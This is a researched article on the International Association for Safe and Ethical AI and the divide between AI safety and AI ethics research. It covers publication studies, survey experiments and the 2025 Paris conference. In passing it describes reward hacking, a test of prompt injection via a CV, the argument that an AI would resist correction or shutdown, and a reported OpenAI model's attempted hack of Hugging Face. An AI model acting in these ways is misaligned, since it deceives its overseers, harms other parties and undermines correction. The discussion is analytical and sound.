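# The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a bridge between AI safety and AI ethics

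## What divides AI safety from AI ethics, and why IASEAI was founded

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a nonprofit that brings together people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence, from biased software to machines that escape human control. Its mission is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ...", according to the Future of Life Institute's grant page, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). The association grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Momentum towards international cooperation on AI then stalled, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI. In May 2024 a steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell set out to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI", and the association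 incorporated that November. It works on technical methods for provably safe and ethical AI and campaigns for enforceable rules instead of industry self-regulation.

The name joins two research communities that had quarrelled in public for some time before the association existed.

### The two communities

AI safety is research on preventing failure, misuse and loss of human control in AI systems, with much attention to catastrophic outcomes. The term also covers the community that does this work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both thought about machines cleverer than people in terms of existential risk: the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry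 into an engineering agenda of five problems:

- negative side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase on its way to the dirt
- reward hacking, when a system scores well on its objective without doing the intended job
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that people cannot check in full
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous errors
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning good behaviour when the world stops resembling the training data.

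Much of AI safety's moral outlook comes from effective altruism, which seeks the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a workshop where the researcher Shazeda Ahmed argued that these shared commitments had made AI safety enviably good at recruiting people and spreading its ideas. Such homogeneity also risks excluding outsiders from the conversation.

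AI ethics here means both research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems already in use, and the people who do it. They draw on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the branch of social science that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers, Roytburg and Miller write, tend to trace it to the institutions and historical inequities behind the system. The two groups also use the word "alignment" differently. Safety researchers ask how to make a system pursue the intended objective, while ethics researchers ask who chose the objective and whose interests it serves.

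If a company trained a model on its past hires to rank job applicants, an ethics researcher would compare how often it shortlisted men and women, look for past managers' prejudices in the data, and check whether rejected applicants could get a reason and an appeal. They might also ask whether the company should rank people by software at all. A safety researcher would want to know what the model had learned to maximise. If the company rewarded it for picking people who stay two years, it might learn to favour applicants who have nowhere else to go, which is reward hacking. The safety researcher would also hide instructions in a CV to see whether the model obeyed them. If the company let the system write to candidates on its own, they would ask who could stop it.

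Some of these questions overlap. A model that goes wrong on unfamiliar applicants will often go wrong on the groups that the company rarely hired, so a test for distributional shift can double as a fairness test. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found ethics researchers working on this. Both communities also want models to be explainable, ethics researchers mostly so that people can hold someone to account after a failure, and safety researchers so that they can prevent the failure. Their methods differ more sharply. Ethics researchers often involve people in designing the systems that affect them, a practice that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost completely absent from AI safety.

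### The distraction argument

A difference in methods would not by itself produce a quarrel. The quarrel comes from the distraction argument, which critics of AI safety have made since at least 2023. It has three premises:

1. Money, talent and public attention for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Catastrophic risk from AI is speculative, while present harm is documented.
3. Concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harm.

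If all three are true, people whom AI is already hurting must wait for justice because other people are worried about the future. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice".

The argument reached a wide public through a dispute over an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and all four objected. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, in a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors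 of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, says they wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Gebru went further that June. She regarded talk of existential threat as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies, according to press reports cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

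Civil society groups at the Bletchley summit made a milder case. In a joint statement posted by the AI Now Institute, one of the signatories, they pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms, and asked governments to enforce existing laws first. They argued that dealing with present harms is "the critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones, because a society without working regulators will not acquire them in an emergency. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The statement did not deny later risks, and a person who takes extinction seriously could accept its argument about which harms to address first.

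Some critics still make the stronger version of this criticism. WAIE+, a New York venture that began in 2018 as Women in AI Ethics, advertised its June 2026 summit by complaining that "imagined catastrophes of the future" divert attention and resources from present dangers. Its main example of a present danger was the use of the chatbot Grok to sexualise women and children.

Swoboda and colleagues have replied to the argument in a long academic paper. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter, so the group is not wholly disinterested. But most of their reply rests on reasoning and public examples that readers can check.

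On scarcity, they answer that attention is not always zero-sum, because people who worry about existential risk have reason to examine many different routes to disaster. They also cite suggestive evidence that interest in existential risk has raised interest in other AI risks. They concede some trade-offs. For example, a team worried about toxic outputs might remove bias from a dataset, while a team worried about loss of control might think that effort useless. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation, likewise describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources. That premise looks sound for money and staff, since a grant or a year of a researcher's time can go to only one project, but doubtful for public attention, since people can worry about two things at once.

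The charge of speculation covers two dangers. One is accident or misuse, which requires no superhuman machine. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2022 that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other danger is a system with goals of its own, and the argument for it has several steps. People cannot specify exactly what they want from a machine, as King Midas could not when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. A system able to improve itself might soon exceed human intelligence. When people discover the mistake and try to correct the system or switch it off, it resists, and by then it can plan better than they can. Doubt about any one step makes the conclusion less likely, and critics are entitled to raise such doubts.

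Critics of AI safety can no longer call all the risks it studies imaginary. In November 2026, AIhub (2026), a website where AI researchers address the public, brought five academics together to discuss an OpenAI model's attempt to hack Hugging Face, the company where Margaret Mitchell works. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought "rogue AI" was a fair label in some sense, and compared the episode to a program that damages a file system before anyone can stop it. An attempted break-in is far less serious than extinction, but it suggests that "speculative" now describes the most extreme outcomes better than the early steps towards them.

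The argument depends mostly on the displacement premise, because scarce resources and uncertain risks harm AI ethics only if one concern crowds out the other. Swoboda and colleagues divide this premise into four alleged effects of talk about existential risk. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

| Alleged effect of talk about existential risk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
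|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is the simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Executives have long done this in other industries, and tobacco and energy firms did it by playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands: in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased Gemini images "unacceptable" |
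| Politicians legislate for AI that does not yet exist | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The replies vary in strength. The veto shows a governor resisting the pull of catastrophic risk, but California's legislature had already spent time on the bill and passed it. Another reply is that search interest in AI ethics has held steady or risen and that ethics organisations are still being funded. Those trends rule out a collapse, but they don't show how much more attention and money ethics would have had if nobody had talked about extinction. Survey experiments come closer to answering that causal question.

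One complaint in the Bletchley statement still stands. Its signatories protested that the organisers had invited only a small subset of civil society, and that treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on risk would concentrate power further. Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's emphasis by comparing it to climate summits, where delegates put warming ahead of habitat loss. That is a fair defence of the agenda, but the signatories also objected to who was invited. An association that runs its own conferences can invite a wider range of people without first settling how likely extinction is.

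### The scoping argument

Critics of AI ethics, in turn, complain that it often makes demands too broad to turn into engineering or rules, which Roytburg and Miller set out as the scoping argument. A developer who is told only that a system must be just or inclusive does not know which data to remove, what to change in training or which test the system has to pass.

Much work in AI ethics is far narrower than that. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's catalogue of its methods includes fairness metrics, algorithmic audits, impact assessments and techniques for minimizing the collection of personal data. One fairness metric compares the rates at which the hiring model shortlists different groups. If it shortlists 10 percent of the men who apply and 6 percent of the women, the ratio is 0.6, and US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Engineers can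 work with such a metric, and lawmakers can work with the demands in the Bletchley statement, which included independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, legal liability and redress when things go wrong, and new powers for regulators to impose sanctions.

The complaint still has some force where the metrics conflict. Suppose two groups of applicants differ in how often their members succeed in the job. An imperfect model cannot, in general, give its scores the same meaning for both groups and also make each kind of error at the same rate for both. Someone has to choose between the two standards, and the choice can't be made on engineering grounds alone. Safety researchers face the same difficulty. Several speakers at the Stanford workshop stressed that there is no agreed definition of "alignment", and Roytburg and Miller report that critics use the word "safetywashing"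 when researchers substitute benchmark scores for moral criteria. Some ethics recommendations were also never meant for engineers. Managers or legislators, for example, should decide whether a company ranks applicants by software.

### Four ways of handling the divide

Both arguments are too strong for goodwill alone to resolve, but neither justifies one community in ignoring the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people deal with the tension.

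Radical confrontation is the attempt to discredit the other side. It can be useful when it rests on careful scholarship, because it exposes assumptions and raises the question of who benefits from them. In hasty posts and social media exchanges, it hardens positions and drives newcomers away. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by Gebru and Émile Torres, is a more sustained example. According to DAIR's summary, it argues that much of the drive to build human-level AI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the movement uses the language of "safety" while its systems harm marginalised groups.

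Disengagement means refusing to discuss the dispute, often in the name of neutrality. Researchers avoid comparing the two agendas, or they attribute the tension to personalities. This prevents open conflict but leaves caricatures unchallenged, such as the belief that all safety researchers are longtermists or that AI ethics is only about biased algorithms.

In compartmentalized coexistence, the two communities share a venue but work and speak in separate tracks. They may each state their priorities without asking each other difficult questions, or assign fairness to one community and alignment to the other without examining how the two interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this helps hold a coalition together, but problems between the fields get no attention, and researchers in each field rediscover what those in the other already know.

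Critical bridging means working together on chosen problems while stating and debating the disagreements that remain. The paper names three practices: structured disagreement, such as debates or adversarial workshops; joint definition of problems, where researchers specify how a safety risk and an ethics risk interact; and joint institutional work, such as evaluations or standards that both sides design. The paper describes critical bridging as one of the most promising ways forward, but acknowledges that confrontation may work better where compromise would only weaken the rules.

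Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three senses of "bridging." People can bridge communities, by linking researchers and institutions; worldviews, by connecting the moral and political values behind each field; or problems, by finding questions that both fields need to answer. Researchers can work on a shared problem without sharing a worldview. For example, safety and ethics researchers could write a paper together on how the hiring model treats unfamiliar applicants and still disagree about longtermism. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT gave an example of a shared problem. He argued that the formal case for worrying about systems that game a proxy for their real goal is also a case for giving more people a say in how developers build and use AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concentrate on problems and leave communities and worldviews to sociologists and anthropologists.

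They also name IASEAI as an existing effort at bridging, and think its community could combine technical depth with social criticism. This is an opinion, since they analysed papers from ethics conferences and from safety researchers and laboratories, but not IASEAI's own proceedings. Their four modes and three senses of bridging can still be used to assess the association. A programme with famous names from both fields would show that IASEAI had begun to link the communities, but it would be equally consistent with the two merely coexisting. Evidence of critical bridging would include sessions where the two sides argue over the distraction argument itself, papers on problems that neither field can solve alone, and governing bodies in which both have real influence.

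## What studies have measured about the divide

Open letters show how the most outspoken members of each community feel about the other, but they are poor evidence of how quieter researchers spend their time. Two pairs of researchers have therefore examined research papers, and a third pair has tested experimentally whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms.

### Who writes papers with whom

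Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together, using the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and AI in general, and five cover natural language processing. The other three are closer to the dispute: the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The proceedings contained 102,329 papers, most of them unrelated to either field.

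Roytburg and Miller narrowed down the papers in two steps. First they kept any paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On a hand-labelled test set, the safety keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers but also wrongly flagged 41 percent of the others, while the ethics keywords caught 80 percent of the ethics papers and wrongly flagged 56 percent of the others. Because the keywords let in so many irrelevant papers, Roytburg and Miller then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each remaining paper's main topic was safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 109 and 113 of them, respectively. The two steps left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

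The study also used the keywords to classify papers. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" if they came from both. The study labelled authors the same way, using all their papers combined. This is a crude way to sort people. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper on whether rejected job applicants get a usable explanation could easily be classified as mixed.

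Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network from the labelled authors, in which each point is a researcher and a line joins two who have written a paper together. They excluded anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people. Homophily, the share of lines that join people in the same group, was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics.

The overall figure is higher than both of its parts. This can happen, for example, in a network of twelve lines where six connect safety researchers to each other, four connect ethics researchers to each other, and two cross between the fields.

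- Overall, 10 of the 12 lines stay within a group, which is 83 percent.
- Eight lines touch a safety researcher and six of those stay within safety, which is 75 percent.
- Six lines touch an ethics researcher and four of those stay within ethics, which is 67 percent.

The two crossing lines count once in the overall figure, but they count against safety and again against ethics.

In the example, the twelve lines have 24 ends, 14 on safety researchers and 10 on ethics researchers. If the ends were paired at random, the share of lines within a group would be (14/24)² + (10/24)², or about 51 percent. The published percentages imply almost the same baseline, so 83 percent is far above chance, and the separation is real among the people counted.

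The published safety and ethics percentages produce the overall figure of 83.1 percent if every collaboration is safety-safety, ethics-ethics or between the two, which leaves no room for a third group. Yet Roytburg and Miller's largest group is mixed authors, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 repeat authors (51 percent), against 1,233 who are pure safety and 1,003 who are pure ethics. The homophily count either leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to the nearer field. The paper describes the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which suggests that it leaves them out.

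How mixed researchers are counted is unclear, and the choice matters a good deal because they make the two fields look less separate. For example, the small network might gain one mixed researcher who has written with three safety researchers and three ethics researchers. Leaving her out keeps homophily at 83 percent. Counting her as a safety researcher puts 13 of 18 lines within a group, or 72 percent. Treating "mixed" as its own group lowers the figure to 10 of 18, or 56 percent.

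The 51 percent figure also calls for caution. An author with a dozen safety papers and a single ethics keyword among them counts as mixed, so the label probably includes many people who are not well versed in both fields. Only 609 papers, 9.5 percent of the total, are mixed. The safest reading of the 83.1 percent figure is that people who work only in one field seldom write with people who work only in the other, which is a narrower claim than a split among everyone who works on AI's harms.

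Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps it takes to get from one researcher to another through chains of co-authors. After five steps, 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs were connected. When they kept the network as it was and dealt out the labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent. That looks like a barrier between the fields until one sees the other pairs:

| Pairs connected within | Safety-safety | Ethics-ethics | Safety-ethics |
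|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five co-authorship steps, a typical ethics researcher is harder to reach from other ethics researchers than from safety researchers. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant. Part of the apparent distance between the fields exists because ethics researchers write in small, scattered groups.

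The 21.5 percent benchmark is probably too high as well, since averaging over all pairs of pure authors gives about 18.6 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that the random labelling also included the mixed authors, which would raise the benchmark only if they were better connected than the rest.

### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few well-connected authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups and found that 58.0 percent ran through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people.

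Nearly every field has professors with very many co-authors, and short chains between any two groups of people tend to run through them. That may be why the two fields seem likely to lose contact if those 46 people all retired. The useful comparison is with networks that lack the divide, and Roytburg and Miller made two. In one, they kept every co-authorship link and shuffled the field labels. In the other, they kept each person's number of co-authors and redrew the links at random.

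| Share of shortest cross-group paths carried by | Top 1% of authors | Top 5% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Lines redrawn | 38.3% | 77.0% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled at random, 52.9 percent of the paths still run through the top 1 percent of authors. Only the remaining five percentage points can reflect the divide. For the top 5 percent of authors, the difference is less than two points. Both differences are statistically significant but small, and most of the concentration would exist even without a divide between the two communities.

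The abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper, as published in IASEAI's proceedings in July 2026, still attributes more than 85 percent of bridging connections to "5% of papers", but the underlying table counts authors, not papers. Shuffling the labels gives 86.4 percent, so the share would also exceed 85 percent if there were no divide between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller's figures also contradict their claim of fragility, which is that connections collapse much faster than in the comparison networks when the best-connected authors are removed. After they removed 200 people, the share of paths carried by the top 5 percent fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with redrawn lines. They also note that the top 1 percent's share drops to zero once 100 authors are gone, but the same happens in both comparison networks, as expected when the top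 1 percent is only 46 people.

The data seem to support a weaker version of the claim, that prolific researchers cross between the fields more than others do. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9 percent of the network, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent. A conference that wanted to link the two fields could sensibly start by inviting these researchers.

These findings cover only conference papers, not journals, company reports or preprints. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly because many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice. This probably leaves out more safety research than ethics research, since safety researchers often publish on their laboratories' websites and never submit to a conference. Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, because a safety researcher may read ethics papers every week and borrow from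 them without ever writing one with an ethicist.

### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for people who work on the same problem but never write together, using 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are everything that AIES and FAccT published between their founding in 2018 and July 2025. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. Sorting papers by source avoids the problem with keywords but assumes that every paper at an ethics conference is an ethics paper.

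The two researchers listed 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. One of them then read the papers' titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks from the combined list. They counted it as overlap when an ethics paper was assigned a safety risk or a safety paper was assigned an ethics risk. They highlight seven areas where overlap was frequent.

| Shared risk | Mostly studied in AI ethics as | Mostly studied in AI safety as |
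|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Explanations that people cannot use or act on | Inner workings that nobody can monitor or control |
| Misspecified systems | Misunderstandings between people and machines, and biases that emerge in use | Poor understanding of what a system should do or can do |
| Weak benchmarks | Bad measures of fairness | Bad measures of robustness, misuse and uncontrolled abilities |
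| Weak governance | Gaps in liability and accountability | Unreliable systems over their whole working life |
| Undisclosed data | Copyright, and illegal or abusive content | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Distribution shift | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and other attacks |

The two fields could use the same test for distribution shift, as with the hiring model and its unfamiliar applicants, but their overlap on governance is mostly in terminology. A lawyer who wants to know whom to sue and an engineer who wants a system to stay reliable for ten years can each do their job without the other. Researchers can use the shared list to look for joint projects, but they still have to show that each topic offers one.

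Each field also studies some risks that get little attention from the other. Ethics researchers cover software that manages workers, the environmental costs of AI and the lack of a way to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers cover collusion between AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

Most of the AI safety literature in the sample is about machines that don't work properly, rather than extinction. The annotator recorded robots and other systems deployed in the physical world 154 times and poor performance 114 times, compared with 40 times for new kinds of cyberattack and 21 for the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The sample may exaggerate this focus, since its 35 sources include groups that work on robotics and autonomous agents. On the ethics side, bias in automated decisions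 was by far the most common concern, with 843 entries.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the fields are converging. They used a program that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, then compared the lists for the two sets of papers year by year. The similarity rose over time, mostly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper while ethics papers stayed roughly where they were.

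The growing similarity between the two fields' papers may not reflect a change in what safety researchers care about, though it would be encouraging if it did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike, which would raise the similarity without any change in content. Both fields may also have started studying the same systems. A safety paper on misbehaving chatbots has much more in common with a paper on biased chatbots than a safety paper on teaching a simulated robot to walk does. Either change could happen without researchers in one field reading the other's work.

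In the October 2026 version of their paper, they tested more directly for that. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full text of all but 19 of the papers. It scored each from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The scores sorted the papers into the four ways of handling the divide:

| Way of handling the divide | Papers |
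|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 32 |

Ethics papers were more prone to confrontation, and safety papers to both coexistence and critical bridging.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but the 95.4 percent figure also includes papers that never mention the other field, because the model gave them the lowest mark for engagement. Most of these papers are silent because their subject is narrow. A paper proposing a better fairness metric, for example, has no particular reason to bring up loss of control. The smaller counts are more informative: of some 3,500 papers, 59 attempt critical bridging and only 32 try to discredit the other side, so the public quarrel rarely appears in the research literature.

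The study has other weaknesses. A single person assigned the risks, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. An abstract can also leave out a concern that the paper discusses at length. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked only at papers, so they missed the blogs and social media where much of the debate takes place.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

The distraction argument is that concern about catastrophe takes something away from people who are being harmed now. Neither study of papers bears on it, but Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and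 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment compared four groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The third experiment asked for all three ratings.

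The doom headlines worked, in the sense that they made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. These are the effects of the doom headlines on those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
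|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first rise, of 0.18 points, was clearly significant. It goes against the distraction argument, because reading about extinction made those people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause everyday harm.

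The only result that favours the argument is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, so critics of AI safety could reasonably have cited it. But it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had people rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Calculations from the published figures suggest that any fall in the third experiment was at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

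Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

This is good evidence on a narrow question. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. The control group had also lived through 2023, when warnings of extinction were all over the news, so the experiments measure the effect of a little more such talk and cannot show what people would think if there had been none. The rating scales also let people give a nine to both deepfakes and extinction, so they don't measure how people would divide limited time or money between the two. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying only that people do not automatically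 lose sight of present problems when others discuss long-term risks.

The experiments test only the last of the argument's three premises, that one concern displaces the other, and only for the worries of ordinary people. They do not address whether catastrophic risk is speculative. They also leave out most of the routes by which displacement is supposed to happen. The four effects that Swoboda and colleagues examined concern investors, technology executives, companies and politicians, and of these only politicians have much reason to follow public opinion. A foundation could move its entire budget from auditing hiring software to preventing AI takeover while the public still worried about both.

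The argument is most plausible for funding. To test it, researchers would have to track particular funders over time and see whether those that took up AI safety cut their ethics grants, or gave less to ethics than similar funders that did not take up safety. None of these studies tracks funders this way, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among their open questions.

Even so, the three designs narrow down what keeps the fields apart. Safety and ethics specialists rarely write together, but they keep encountering the same problems, and the public seems able to worry about both sets of harms at once. A lack of shared subject matter and competition for public concern are therefore poor explanations for the separation. Separate funders, separate conferences and mutual distrust are more plausible, and a new association can most easily address the separate conferences.

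## What IASEAI's conferences, governance and papers show

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Heads of government were due in the city days later for the AI Action Summit. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied by submitting a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The CDAC Network says thousands took part, a figure that probably includes livestream viewers.

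### The speakers in 2025

ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, lists ten main speakers. Five came from AI safety: Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Two came from AI ethics: Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face and Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental harms at the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa, both Nobel laureates, belong to neither community but spoke about harms that ethics researchers study. The tenth was Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy.

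Russell opened with a warning that compared humanity to passengers boarding an aeroplane that must stay aloft forever, with no safety standards in place, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*. Dragan argued that there is "a clear technical path to misalignment". Tegmark wanted society to build "tool AI", which does useful jobs such as medical research, and to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match people at nearly everything. He also argued that regulation is feasible, since drug companies don't tell the US Food and Drug Administration that next year's release is inevitable, as the computer scientist Alistair Knott recorded in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*.

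Stiglitz borrowed a term from safety researchers when he argued that companies' interests are not "aligned" with society's, and that regulation can only partly fix this. His main worries were inequality, a single firm dominating the market, and the spread of false information. Ressa said that online platforms reward lying and that this helps autocrats win elections. According to Knott, she pointed at the "AI people" in the audience as responsible. This was the closest to a confrontation that he recorded, though she was accusing the people who build such systems, only some of whom were safety researchers.

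Mitchell's talk is the best evidence that the two communities found common ground. In 2023 she had objected to the pause letter issued by Tegmark's institute. Two years later she told the conference that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed", according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), a detailed account by an attendee. The account also groups her with Bengio and Tegmark as critics of the unchecked pursuit of AGI. Forrester reports a consensus among Hinton, Mitchell, Dragan and Bengio that nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it. A shared position on autonomous agents gives both sides something specific to work on, though it doesn't show that their worldviews had moved closer.

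### Whether the two sides debated

SCTY calls AGI versus tool AI "a central debate" of the conference, yet every speaker it quotes on the question favours limits. The obvious debate would have been between Hinton and Mitchell. In his remote keynote, Hinton asked whether AI systems understand what they say. He argued that language models adjust the meaning of each word to its context, much as brains do, and that calling them autocomplete is no objection because people also reconstruct their memories. He added that machines can share trillions of bits at once while people pass on knowledge in small pieces, which led him to a "very scary conclusion", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*.

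Mitchell is a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", the best-known statement of the opposite view, that language models string words together without reference to meaning. The question matters to the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics because warnings about machines outwitting people are easier to believe if Hinton is right, and look more like hype if Mitchell's paper is. The accounts by Knott, SCTY, Forrester and the Schwartz Reisman Institute don't describe any exchange between Hinton and Mitchell on this question.

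The closing panel, "Strategic Foresight for Safe and Ethical AI", was closer to a mixed discussion. It covered existential risk and who decides when AI is "safe enough". The panellists were Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk; Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department; Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar; and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy nonprofit. Ord argued that even unlikely catastrophes deserve serious attention. Hadfield argued that governments don't yet know which limits to set, but should start building the legal capacity to set them. Civil society groups had made a similar case at Bletchley for building up regulators first. But no panellist was a prominent critic of AI safety, so the distraction argument had no obvious advocate.

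The moderator was Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the study that distinguishes the four ways of handling the divide. She and Gyevnár name IASEAI as a bridging effort already under way, so she is writing about an organisation whose conference she helped to run.

By their definitions, most of the main programme was compartmentalized coexistence, or more exactly what they call "representation-without-contestation".

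### A problem that needed both fields

A session on social choice did better. Social choice is the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Companies often train chatbots by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. A program learns from these choices how to score answers, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Under the usual model, called Bradley-Terry-Luce, people prefer an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* with probability exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)). Evi Micha, a computer scientist, showed that this model violates basic principles of social choice and proposed new rules for learning the scores.

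A small example illustrates one way the model can go wrong. Five people compare three answers, A, B and C, two at a time:

- Three people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C.
- Two people prefer B to C, C to A, and B to A.

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so a majority vote would choose A. But A wins only six of its ten comparisons, while B wins seven because all five people prefer B to C. When people compare every pair equally often, the model ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first.

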